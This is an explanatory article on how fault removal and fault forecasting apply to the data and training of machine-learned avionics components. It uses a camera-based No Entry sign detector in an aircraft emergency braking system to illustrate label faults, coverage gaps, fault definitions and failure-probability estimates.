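# Fault removal and fault forecasting for the data and training stages of machine-learned avionics components

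## What are fault removal and fault forecasting, and where do data and training enter?

Fault removal and fault forecasting are two activities of dependability engineering, which concerns systems whose service people can justifiably trust. Fault removal means verifying a system, diagnosing the faults that verification reveals, and correcting them. Fault forecasting means estimating how many faults a system contains now, how many will become evident later, and their likely consequences. Engineers developed both activities for physical equipment and hand-written software.

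Avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, may come to include machine-learned components, which rely partly on a mathematical function obtained from example data. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported in November 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no such components, even in their entertainment systems. Most of a learned component's behaviour comes from a dataset and a training run, so engineers who want to remove its faults or forecast their effects have to deal with the data and the training as well as the code.

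An aircraft emergency braking system is a convenient example. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a case study, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) revised its architecture and safety assessment. During taxiing, the system warns the crew when the aircraft comes close to a No Entry sign. The aim is to keep the aircraft from rolling into a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway, or onto a surface not built for aircraft, such as a road that crosses its path.

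A forward-facing camera supplies video, which pre-processing software converts into images of the same type as those used in training. A deep convolutional neural network then returns a detection or a non-detection for each image. Post-processing software checks a short run of these results and confirms a sign only if the run contains enough detections. After a confirmation, a braking controller sends an alert to the flight warning system. The controller can also activate the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of his analysis. Pilots still watch for signs and slow down when they see one, so the alert is extra protection in case their attention wanders.

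The trained model in this system is the neural network, treated as a fixed mathematical function. The learned component includes the model, the hardware and software that run it, and the pre-processing and post-processing. Dmitriev and colleagues had placed the confirmation step in the braking controller, but Pai moved it into the learned component because he considers it inseparable from sign detection. As a result, the network can miss a sign in one image without the component failing.

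### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the definitions of failure, error and fault in general use. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise.

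Suppose the programmers of the braking controller want to spare the crew repeated alerts for the same sign. They add a variable that records "already warned" but forget the instruction that clears it once the aircraft has turned away. The missing instruction is the fault, and it lies dormant until the first alert of the day. When the aircraft then leaves that sign behind, the variable still reads "already warned", and this wrong value is the error. It has no effect if the aircraft reaches its stand without meeting another No Entry sign. If the aircraft does meet one, the network detects the sign and the post-processing confirms it, but the controller sends no alert, and this missing alert is the failure.

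Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification describes the intended function badly. This matters a good deal for learned components because their specification is partly a collection of examples.

Two other uses of the word "error" can cause confusion. Machine-learning writers use it for a model's wrong output, which can be called a "misprediction" to keep the meanings separate. Aviation standards use "development errors" for mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, which are faults in dependability terms.

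The same alert can also be missing because low sun washes out the sign and the network keeps failing to detect it all the way to the restricted area. In this case, every instruction has run as written and no part has broken. The cause is presumably in the data or the training, although writers on the subject disagree about how to define a fault in a learned component.

### Four means of dependability

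Avižienis and colleagues divide the methods for achieving dependability into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults from entering the system, for instance through coding rules or clear written instructions for image labelers. Fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present, as when the braking system's confirmation step accepts a sign despite a few missed images. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates what remains. Prevention and tolerance give a system the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting aim to justify confidence that it has that ability.

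Fault removal has three steps: verification, diagnosis and correction. Verification checks whether the system has its required properties, by testing, review, analysis or mathematical proof. In the example, a test with two No Entry signs in one taxi run would reveal the missing alert. Diagnosis traces the failure to its cause. Here, an engineer reads the controller's code and finds that nothing clears the variable. Correction adds an instruction to clear it. Engineers then repeat the verification, since a correction can introduce a new fault. This cycle works reasonably well with ordinary code because diagnosis usually ends at an identifiable place and a correction there leaves most of the program unchanged. It is far less clear whether either is true of a set of several million numerical weights.

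Forecasting can be qualitative or quantitative. Qualitative forecasting identifies, classifies and ranks the ways a system can fail, without assigning probabilities to them. Pai does some of this when he divides the malfunctions of the braking system's alert into alerts the crew should not have received and alerts they should have received but did not. He argues that Dmitriev and colleagues wrongly equated a missing alert with a loss of the alerting function, because an alert can fail to appear while both the braking system and the flight warning system are available and operating. This correction matters for a learned component, because an analyst who looks only for broken equipment would overlook the low-sun case.

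Quantitative forecasting estimates probabilities. A common tool is the fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of smaller events lead to an undesired event at the top. Engineers assign a probability to each event at the bottom and calculate upwards. If events are independent and all of them must occur, their probabilities multiply. If any one of them is enough and each is rare, the probabilities roughly add. Other quantitative methods extrapolate from the failures testers have observed so far to future failures.

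### How a learned component comes about

In supervised learning, every example in the dataset includes the answer the model should give. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French industrial and research workgroup, covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Delseny and colleagues considered this limited scope a reasonable first step towards certification. Their outline of the development process starts with the safety assessment of the whole system and reaches the data only after several more steps.

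Once engineers know what the braking system must do and how serious its failures would be, they write requirements for the learned component and describe its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it must work. For the sign detector, these conditions might include light, weather, sign designs, and the distances and angles from which the camera records a sign. The description defines the range of inputs for which the component must answer correctly. It does not specify how to get from the input to the answer, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a No Entry sign. Delseny and colleagues point out that developers often turn to machine learning for problems like this, where a full specification is hard to give.

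Data collection determines which examples the model can learn from. For the braking system, these are camera images from airports. If nobody has recorded a sign in heavy rain, the dataset has no such example until someone goes back and collects one.

People then label each image, often with the help of software, recording whether it contains a No Entry sign and where the sign is. These labels define the correct output for all later stages. A wrong label among the training images pushes the model towards a wrong output, and a wrong label among the test images makes a correct output look like a misprediction.

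Engineers then split the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to determine the model's weights and the validation set to compare candidate models and settings. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate performance on images that had no influence on any earlier choice. A model can reproduce the answers in its training set almost perfectly and still do badly on new images, so its score on the training set is a poor guide to its performance in service.

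Before training, engineers choose the network's structure, a loss function and a training algorithm. The loss function expresses the difference between the model's outputs and the labels as one number, which the algorithm is meant to reduce. The weights usually start at random values. The algorithm runs a batch of images through the network, computes the loss, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower it, and adjusts all the weights in those directions. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the final weights are the product of the training run.

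The trained network will normally differ from the function the engineers wanted, and Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of the difference. Approximation error arises because the chosen structure limits which functions the network can represent, so even the best of them may differ from the target. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best may not be the best the structure allows. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm stops short of the best fit. All three terms use "error" in its statistical sense. The distinction is useful here because each error relates to a different decision: the choice of model structure, the selection of data, or the conduct of the training run.

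Engineers usually train several candidate models and select one by its results on the validation set. Pai writes the selected model as a function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of outputs *Y*. The model is correct if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, where *g* is the true function that the engineers want, which is generally unknown. Since learning has ended, *f* no longer changes, so an image that produces a wrong output once will produce the same wrong output every time it recurs.

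Implementation turns this function into software on the aircraft's own hardware and fixes the form in which it will run. This step can introduce familiar faults, such as a wrong representation of the weights, too little memory, or a loss of numerical precision compared with the training computer. Delseny and colleagues consider existing development standards applicable to this step. Integration then connects the component with the camera, the controller and the flight warning system, and fixes the configuration that goes into service. In practice, the work doesn't follow this order strictly, because engineers go back to collect more images after a poor validation result and update the safety assessment throughout.

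### Assurance levels, failure targets and the place of data

Aircraft certification starts from the aircraft's functions and the harm their failure could do. Engineers follow two system-level standards, ARP4754B for development and ARP4761A for safety assessment. Under these standards, they allocate the functions to systems and identify failure conditions, which are the aircraft-level conditions that failures can cause. They rank each condition by severity as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

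The severity of a failure condition determines two requirements. The first is a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of that condition. Pai gives 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor condition, and Delseny and colleagues give 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic one, the loss of flight control on a large transport aircraft. The second is a development assurance level, a grade from E to A that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function or item.

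The level depends on what the aircraft does with an output, so the same technology can have very different levels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a camera-based detector for airport signs, closely related to the one in the braking system. If the detector only informs pilots, its failures have minor effects, and its developers showed compliance at level D. If its data feed an aircraft's autonomous control, the level could be B or A. In the braking system, where pilots remain the main safeguard, a malfunction of the alert counts as minor. Pai uses this rating to derive a limit on how often the network may miss a sign.

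Ordinary airborne software has an assurance level but no numerical failure target. According to Pai, engineers have so far broken down, allocated and verified quantitative safety objectives only for hardware items. DO-178C (software) and DO-254 (programmable hardware) deliberately avoid the concept of failure probability. They call for rigorous processes to identify and correct development errors, with more rigour at higher assurance levels.

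This division makes sense because hardware and software fail differently. Nobody can predict when an individual hardware part will wear out or break, but engineers can measure how often such failures occur across many copies. Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same faults, which only a design change can remove. Conventional fault trees therefore include random hardware failures but leave out mistakes in software logic. In dependability terms, airborne software undergoes fault removal but not quantitative fault forecasting.

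A learned component does not fit well on either side of this division. On the process side, software engineers refine requirements into code and can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. The code that runs a neural network consists largely of repeated multiplications and additions, and a single image may exercise nearly all of it. Reviewing and testing that code can reveal coding faults but not why the network misses a sign in low sun, because that behaviour depends on weights learned from the data. Delseny and colleagues suggest that one could treat the data as detailed requirements. However, the existing standards do not cover data collection, labelling or training. Luettig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after comparing the aviation standards with machine learning, and add that inspecting a model's internals offers only limited verification. Authorities and industry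 committees have begun to write guidance to fill this gap.

Developers of trained models already measure performance as a rate of wrong outputs, so a failure target like those used for hardware looks more promising, although a trained model does not fail at random as a worn part does. Delseny and colleagues describe machine learning as fundamentally stochastic, while Pai describes the trained model as deterministic. Both descriptions can hold, because chance enters through the sampling of the data, the random starting weights, and the images the camera delivers in service, but not between the model's input and its output. Pai uses this to justify assigning the model a probability, since if inputs arrive with certain frequencies, wrong outputs do too. He therefore includes insufficient performance of the learned component in his fault tree alongside the hardware failures, and he acknowledges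 that this departs from conventional practice. The accuracy of the resulting figure is limited by how well the frequency of each kind of input is known.

The right balance between fault removal and fault forecasting may depend on how good the model is. Delseny and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with the acceptable risk for the system. If the uncertainty is much higher, more rigorous development cannot make up for it, and the system needs a safeguard that does not depend on the model, such as pilots looking out of the window in the case of the braking system. If the two are of the same order, engineers have to control both development faults and model uncertainty and keep their sum within the accepted risk. If the uncertainty is much lower, development faults dominate and the existing standards suffice. The scheme is plausible, but engineers must quantify the model's uncertainty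 to tell which case applies, and the software standards give them no method for doing so.

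## What counts as a fault when behaviour is learned from data?

Suppose the sign detector in the emergency braking system works well by day but misses many No Entry signs at dusk. Its developers find several possible causes. Few of the training images were taken at dusk, which is a coverage gap, a set of operating conditions that the dataset represents too thinly or not at all. Some of the dusk images have label faults, meaning wrong recorded answers, because the labelers could barely see the sign and recorded that there was none. The developers had also chosen the final model by its average score on the validation set, which dusk images barely affected. The camera also produces dark, noisy images in poor light.

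Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, and any of these candidates would qualify under that definition. The missing instruction in the braking controller was easier to judge as the fault, because the code departed from the programmers' intention at one identifiable place. The error at dusk can't be traced to one place in this way, and new images, corrected labels, another selection rule or a better camera might each help.

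Standard vocabulary does not settle what counts as a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. Avižienis and colleagues reverse the order, so that a fault leads to an error.

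Some researchers doubt that the word "fault" applies to learned behaviour. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and developers expect some of it. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly argues that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee correct answers to everything.

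To apply fault removal, engineers still need a fault they can locate and correct, and correcting it should stop the failure. If they also want to forecast failures from the number of remaining faults, they must be able to count them. Current definitions meet these requirements to varying degrees.

### Faults as human choices

Delseny and colleagues expect a learned component to give some wrong outputs because learning is statistical. They therefore define a fault in the design process as a human action or choice that could affect the system's overall safety, not as the wrong output. Their example is a developer who sets all the initial weights to zero. The neurons in a layer then receive identical adjustments and cannot learn different things. In the dusk case, the faults would be decisions such as sending the camera crew out only in office hours or selecting the model by its average score.

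If developers kept records, they can usually find a choice of this kind, change it and retrain. Counting faults is harder, because a decision to collect images only by day could be one fault or one for each airport the crew visited.

The main difficulty is linking a fault to the failure it causes. Delseny and colleagues set out to examine every engineering activity, including the specification, data collection, initial weights, optimisation method and software framework. They wanted to identify where a fault could enter in each activity and how it would affect the system's behaviour, and then find ways to prevent, detect or mitigate it. They report that finding the consequences for system safety was "intractable in practice" because the training phase is too opaque and complex.

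They therefore examined only how choices affect intermediate properties that should give confidence in a learned component, which is a more manageable question. One of these properties is robustness, the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs and to respond equivalently to similar inputs. The developers of the sign detector could darken a daylight image step by step, record when the detection disappears, and compare models from different training choices. But they would still need a separate argument that this kind of robustness prevents missed alerts on a real taxiway.

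Software researchers have used a narrower version of the same idea. *TopoMap* (2025) reports that Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues defined a deep-learning fault as an inadequacy of the component caused by a human mistake in development or training. This definition excludes reasonable choices that turn out badly. It also makes faults seem countable, and one team collected 447 from programmers' forums and code repositories. However, according to *TopoMap*, no study of such faults had tried to identify the regions of the input space that trigger them, so the collections do not connect a mistake with the conditions under which it matters.

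The reported faults can also be hard to confirm. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) re-examined a benchmark of 58 faulty models and their repaired versions, checking each against the original report and trying to reproduce the fault. Nine remained after it discarded cases where it could not expose the fault or where the repair brought no statistically significant improvement.

Even a confirmed fault may have more than one correct description. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four tools that look for faults in a network's structure and training settings, such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. When they accepted only the one repair on record for each model, the best tool identified on average 31% of the faults. They then looked for other repairs by changing the settings, training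 each candidate ten times because results vary between runs, and keeping each change whose average accuracy was equivalent to or better than that of the known repair. When these alternatives also counted as correct, the best average rose to 61%.

The tools' output was the same in both comparisons, but the list of acceptable answers differed, because several different changes repaired the same model about equally well. These experiments concerned structure and settings rather than data, but the dusk case is plausibly similar. If new images and a different loss function would each restore detection, the developers cannot say whether the fault was in the data or the loss function, and the number of faults they count depends on which repair they try.

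### Faults as insufficiencies of the trained model

Another approach places the fault in the trained model. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain of fault, error and failure to learned components. Limits in the training data or the architecture cause an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and lead to a wrong output. A safety-related failure occurs if post-processing does not adequately compensate for that output and the output can lead to an unsafe action.

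The dusk case fits this scheme well. The shortage of dusk images is a cause, the network's weak recognition of dim signs is the insufficiency, and an evening taxi run is the triggering condition. Like a dormant fault in code, the insufficiency does no harm until such a run. Burton takes much of this vocabulary from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction in the usual sense.

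Developers can locate an insufficiency by describing the conditions that reveal it. Several groups have also tried to locate it inside the network, which is harder. The method in *DeepFault* (2019) identifies "highly erroneous neurons". Sohn and colleagues search the last layer for weights that strongly affect both the loss and the output, then adjust them directly. In one image classifier, this reduced the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5%. They acknowledge that the weight with the highest impact is not necessarily the cause of the misbehaviour, so their method can find where a correction partly works without diagnosing the fault.

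The usual correction is to add data and retrain, but Sohn and colleagues stress that this may not remove the unwanted behaviour. Burton notes that one model may have to meet several safety goals with incompatible acceptance criteria. For example, a detector that responds to fainter signs could well raise more false alerts. Post-processing that catches the wrong outputs can stop the failure without removing the insufficiency.

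Insufficiencies are poorly suited to counting because they have no natural boundaries. "Weak at dusk", "weak at low contrast" and "weak on small signs in dim light" overlap, so nobody can say whether they are one insufficiency or three. Burton instead considers the probability that the component meets its guarantees over the inputs it has to handle.

### Data threats

The most detailed classification of faults for aviation comes from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The paper starts from three classes of fault that dependability engineers already use: development faults, which people introduce while making the system; physical faults in its hardware; and interaction faults, which come from outside during use. However, a monitor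 that protects the network in flight receives only data, and most faults do not correspond to any particular set of images.

Dario and colleagues therefore add the concept of a data threat, an input that could make the model fail. The input may fall outside the operational design domain, or inside it but outside the distribution of the training data. It may also resemble the training data and still produce a wrong output, which they call an in-distribution error.

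When a network misses a sign at dusk, the same image and wrong output could belong to any of these categories, depending on the operating conditions the developers specified and the training data they collected. If the operational design domain covers only daylight, the dusk image violates it, and the cause is an interaction fault. If the domain includes dusk but the training set contains few dusk images, the image is out of distribution, and the weakness dates from development. If the training set contains plenty of dusk images and the network still misses the sign, it is an in-distribution error, and Dario and colleagues say engineers can rarely understand the reasons for such errors.

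Developers could turn a development fault into an interaction fault by removing dusk from the operational design domain. That would protect the aircraft only if crews stopped using the system at dusk or a monitor recognised the condition. The runway experiment suggests that recognising it is hard. The experiment's domain required clear daylight and good weather, but the image data included no record of lighting or weather, so the domain monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. A dusk image from a normal approach would have passed. A separate monitor, which compared brightness and three other image properties with their usual range in training, might have caught it.

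Data threats are easy to locate when engineers can compare the input with a stated limit. To locate an in-distribution error, they need to know the right answer for that image, and in service they usually don't. The set of threatening images is also practically endless, so engineers can count only the categories. Using a monitor to reject an image is fault tolerance rather than fault removal, because the model stays the same. Rejection works if another source of information can take over. In the braking system, a rejected dusk image produces no detection and therefore no alert, which is the failure the developers wanted to stop, although the system could notify the crew that it was unavailable.

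### Clusters of mispredictions

Testing researchers instead start with the wrong outputs and group those that seem to have the same cause. If the detector misses signs in 300 dusk images, it would be absurd to count 300 faults. For this reason, *CAFD* (2026) describes failure rates as a highly misleading way to compare fault detection methods. It treats faults as the distinct root causes of failures and estimates them by clustering.

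Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed an early version of this method for car systems, such as one that determines where a driver is looking. They define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. For each image with a wrong result, they compute how much every neuron contributed to that result, then group images with similar patterns into clusters. Each network yielded 11 to 20 clusters. Retraining with new images resembling those in the clusters raised accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points.

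One of their examples shows a weakness in calling a cluster a cause. A network labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set has a severe gender imbalance, and an engineer notices that the doctors in the misclassified images have long hair. The engineer still has to infer from this shared feature that the imbalance caused the errors. The braking system's developers would likewise learn where to look from a cluster of dim signs, but not whether the labels, the number of images or the camera was responsible.

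In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) counted each cluster of mispredicted images as one fault. They used a separate, pretrained network to extract 512 numerical features from each image, then added its true and predicted classes. They reduced these features to fewer dimensions and grouped the images by density, setting isolated ones aside. Across six combinations of model and dataset, they counted between 85 and 187 faults.

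They also tested whether the clusters behave like faults. For each of the ten largest clusters in two models, they retrained the model on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. The original model had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the two models correctly classified on average 67% and 69% of the held-out images. They also correctly classified 28% and 30% of the images in the other clusters, which were not added to the training data.

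The difference between the two results is large enough to suggest that the clusters correspond to something real, but it is less convincing as evidence that they are separate faults. Nearly a third of the images in a "corrected" cluster still produced wrong outputs, and the model also improved on more than a quarter of the images elsewhere. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that correcting one fault may partly correct related ones. Some of the improvement could also come from retraining itself, since repeating a run can change a model's outputs even without new data. Small clusters, which may matter most for rare conditions, had too few images to test.

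The count also depends on how the researchers group the images. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares several grouping procedures by a score from −1 to 1, where higher means better separated groups. On a dataset of Android apps, the score was 0.83 with one method of compressing the features and 0.06 with another. Researchers can pick the procedure with the best score, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, but a high score does not prove that each group has one cause.

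Clusters of mispredictions come closest to meeting all the requirements, since they give developers a place to start, material for retraining and something to measure. However, they cover only mispredictions that somebody has already found, so if the test set contains no dusk images, developers will not find a cluster for dusk.

The definitions describe different points on one causal path, so they conflict less than they appear to. A human choice shapes the data and the training, which leave the model with an insufficiency. The insufficiency produces a failure region, a set of inputs on which the model gives wrong outputs, and a cluster is a sample from that region. Fault removal requires tracing this path back from the cluster to the choice, which is difficult because several choices can contribute to the same failure region and one choice can contribute to many. In code, the programmer's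 mistake, the wrong instruction and the resulting failure are usually so closely linked that nobody needs to decide which one to count as the fault.

### Systematic failures that look random

The dusk misses also differ from hardware failures in that they are systematic, as the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, cited by Delseny and colleagues, uses the term. They have a deterministic relation to a cause because the trained model is fixed.

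Training involves chance, so two teams with different samples of airport images may produce detectors that fail on different dusk images. Once training ends, each detector has its own fixed failure region. Rerunning the same test images therefore gives no new information, and a second copy of the same model offers no protection because it fails on the same images.

In service, the failures nevertheless look random, because nobody controls when an aircraft will meet a sign in bad light. Pai expresses this as a probability of failure:

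Pr(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) = Σ **1**_f(*x*) · Pr_X(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*, and *y* is the correct answer for each. **1**_f(*x*) equals 1 if the model's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The inputs for which it equals 1 form the failure region. Pr_X(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. These probabilities form the operational profile, which depends on airports, seasons and schedules, not on the model.

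An example with invented figures shows how much the profile matters. Suppose the network misses the sign in 60% of dusk images and 5% of all others. At an airport where 2% of the images with a sign are taken at dusk, the probability of a miss is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.061. At a northern airport in winter, where the share is 10%, it is 0.105. Pai derives a requirement of at most 0.1 per image for this system, which the network would meet at the first airport but not at the second.

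Misses also occur together, which the average does not show. Images from one taxi run have nearly the same light, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. Pai's confirmation rule requires at least six detections in a run of twelve images. With a 60% miss rate, a run at dusk would contain about five detections on average, so the alert would often fail to appear even at the airport where the overall figure looks acceptable. Pai treats the model's failures as equivalent to random ones and assumes that responses within a run are independent. These assumptions make the calculation possible, but independence is doubtful when failures depend on the light.

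### Mispredictions that no model could avoid

Better data or training might not cure all of the dusk misses. Suppose that low light reduces different signs to the same grey patch in 100 images, of which 70 contain a No Entry sign and 30 contain another sign. A fixed model has to give all 100 the same answer. If it answers "No Entry", it is wrong 30 times, and no amount of training can improve on that. If it answers "not No Entry", it is wrong 70 times, and 40 of those mispredictions were avoidable.

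Delseny and colleagues give the general form of this distinction. The risk *R*(*f*) of a model is its average loss over all the pairs of input and correct answer that could occur. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a misprediction. The Bayes risk *R*\* is the smallest risk that any function of the same inputs could achieve, which is 0.3 in the example. The excess risk, *R*(*f*) − *R*\*, is the part that a better model could remove. It consists of approximation error from the model's structure, estimation error from the sample of data, and optimisation error from the training run.

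The idea requires that the same image can have different correct answers on different occasions. Pai's true function *g* gives one required answer for every image, which rules this out, so under his definition of correctness every misprediction is avoidable in principle. The two views hardly differ for sharp daylight images, but they do differ for images taken at dusk, where the view that allows for ambiguous images seems more realistic.

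Developers cannot calculate how much of the risk is avoidable, because both *R*(*f*) and *R*\* depend on the true distribution of inputs and answers, which nobody knows. A dataset gives only an estimate of *R*(*f*). As a rough check, developers can show people the images the model missed. If people can easily read the sign, the image contains the information and a better model could presumably use it. If they can't, the error may still be avoidable, because a network might pick up differences that people overlook.

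What counts as unavoidable also depends on the equipment. A more sensitive camera changes the inputs and can lower the Bayes risk. The post-processing may recover a sign from a sequence of images when no single image is good enough. A miss that the network could not have avoided can therefore still result from a fault in the sense of Delseny and colleagues, namely the choice of camera. Under the cluster definition, the grey patches would be one more fault, and the developers might spend months collecting dusk images and retraining without any effect on it. They would do better to check first whether the signs are visible in the images. If they aren't, the remedy is a different camera or a daylight limit that the system can enforce.

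## How are faults in the data found and removed?

If people can read the signs in the dusk images that the sign detector missed, its developers have good reason to check their data for label faults and coverage gaps. Two other kinds of fault may not show up in the test results. In leakage, information about the test images gets into the training, so a mediocre model scores well. An attacker may also have altered examples.

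*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for estimating a failure probability from test data. Developers must not have used the data to train or tune the model, the inputs must be representative of those in service, and the labels must be correct. Leakage, coverage gaps and label faults each break one of these conditions, so they affect fault forecasting as well as fault removal.

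### Label faults

The simplest way to verify labels is to check all of them a second time, but this costs too much for a large dataset. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm called confident learning to pick out suspicious labels, so that people had to check only those.

Confident learning starts with cross-validation. For the sign detector, developers would divide the labelled images into perhaps five parts, train a model on four and apply it to the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held out once. Each image then has a predicted probability for every class from a model that did not train on that image. A model that had trained on the image might reproduce its label even if the label was wrong.

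The algorithm next sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on images carrying its label. Suppose this average is 0.9 for "No Entry" and 0.7 for "no sign". If the model gives an image labelled "no sign" a probability of 0.95 for "No Entry", the algorithm counts it as a probable No Entry sign with a wrong label. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about some classes than others.

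From these counts, the algorithm builds a table with a row for each given label *ỹ* and a column for each probable true label *y*\*. It rescales each row to match the number of images with that label, then divides by the size of the dataset. The cell p̂(*ỹ* = *i*, *y*\* = *j*) now estimates the share of the dataset that has the label *i* and should have the label *j*. Labels on the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, are correct, so the estimated label-fault rate is

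ρ = 1 − Σᵢ p̂(*ỹ* = *i*, *y*\* = *i*)

If the diagonal adds up to 0.99 in a dataset of 10,000 images, an estimated 100 labels are wrong. To choose which 100 to review, the algorithm takes the probability of each image's given label and subtracts the highest probability of any other class. For the image above, with only two classes, this margin is 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90. Human reviewers then check the 100 images with the lowest margins.

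Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten widely used datasets and showed each flagged example to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which had far too many flagged labels to check, they reviewed a random sample. These were the results in 2021:

| Dataset | Content | Labels flagged | Wrong among those checked | Estimated label-fault rate |
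|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
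| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | line drawings | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

The rates are minimum values because the workers saw only flagged labels. To find what the algorithm had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them unflagged, spending 67 seconds on each compared with the online workers' 5 seconds. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since the algorithm had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate from 6% to nearly 20%. Confident learning had therefore found less than a third of the label faults, although it was good for deciding where to look first.

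The figure of 20% also depends on what counts as a wrong label. The 16% error rate among unflagged pictures consists of 9% for which both the given label and another applied, only 3% for which another label was clearly better, and a remainder for which neither fitted. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of the pictures and had to discuss the others. Labels for the sign detector leave less room for disagreement, but people may still differ over a sign that is half hidden or barely visible.

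*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, describes a later trial with aviation data that shows what can go wrong if developers skip the cross-validation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They ran Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, on photographs of aircraft skin in which a model is meant to detect dents and lightning damage. Cleanlab reported no problems in the test set, which was very small. It flagged three labels among the images used to develop the model, but all three were correct, and the model had missed damage that the labelers had marked. Because the model had trained on these same images, the MLEAP team considered the three reports artefacts of the set-up and drew no conclusion about the dataset.

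Diagnosis means finding out why a label is wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found that most mislabeling was systematic, such as regular confusion between similar classes. If the wrong labels in the sign dataset come mainly from one labeler, or from a week when the instructions were unclear, the developers should recheck every label from that labeler or week. They can also correct the instructions to prevent further faults of the same kind.

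A wrong label is easy to correct if the right one is obvious. On ImageNet, however, the online workers agreed on a clear replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels. Developers can remove the other examples or allow several labels for one image. Removing examples from a test set for a safety function is risky, because ambiguous images tend to be difficult and the model will seem better without them. After correcting training labels, developers need to retrain the model, which can change its behaviour on other inputs.

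Confident learning can miss systematic label faults altogether. The algorithm assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. This is doubtful for the sign detector, since labelers are more likely to overlook a sign at dusk than at noon. If they labeled nearly every dusk sign as "no sign", the model would learn to do the same. Its predictions would then match the wrong labels, so the algorithm would not flag them.

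Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared 34 ImageNet models on the images whose labels they had corrected. The large network NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had evidently reproduced more of the labelling mistakes. The ranking on the whole dataset did not change, since only 2.9% of images had correctable label faults, but in a simulation with about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. Developers who choose a model by its score on poorly labelled images may therefore choose the wrong one. For the sign detector, an independent source of labels would help, such as an airport map that gives the position of every sign.

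### Estimating how many label faults remain

A dataset has a fixed number of labels, so developers with a clear rule for what makes a label correct could check them all and count the faults, given enough time. They can instead check a sample and use the same statistics as a factory inspector who examines part of a batch.

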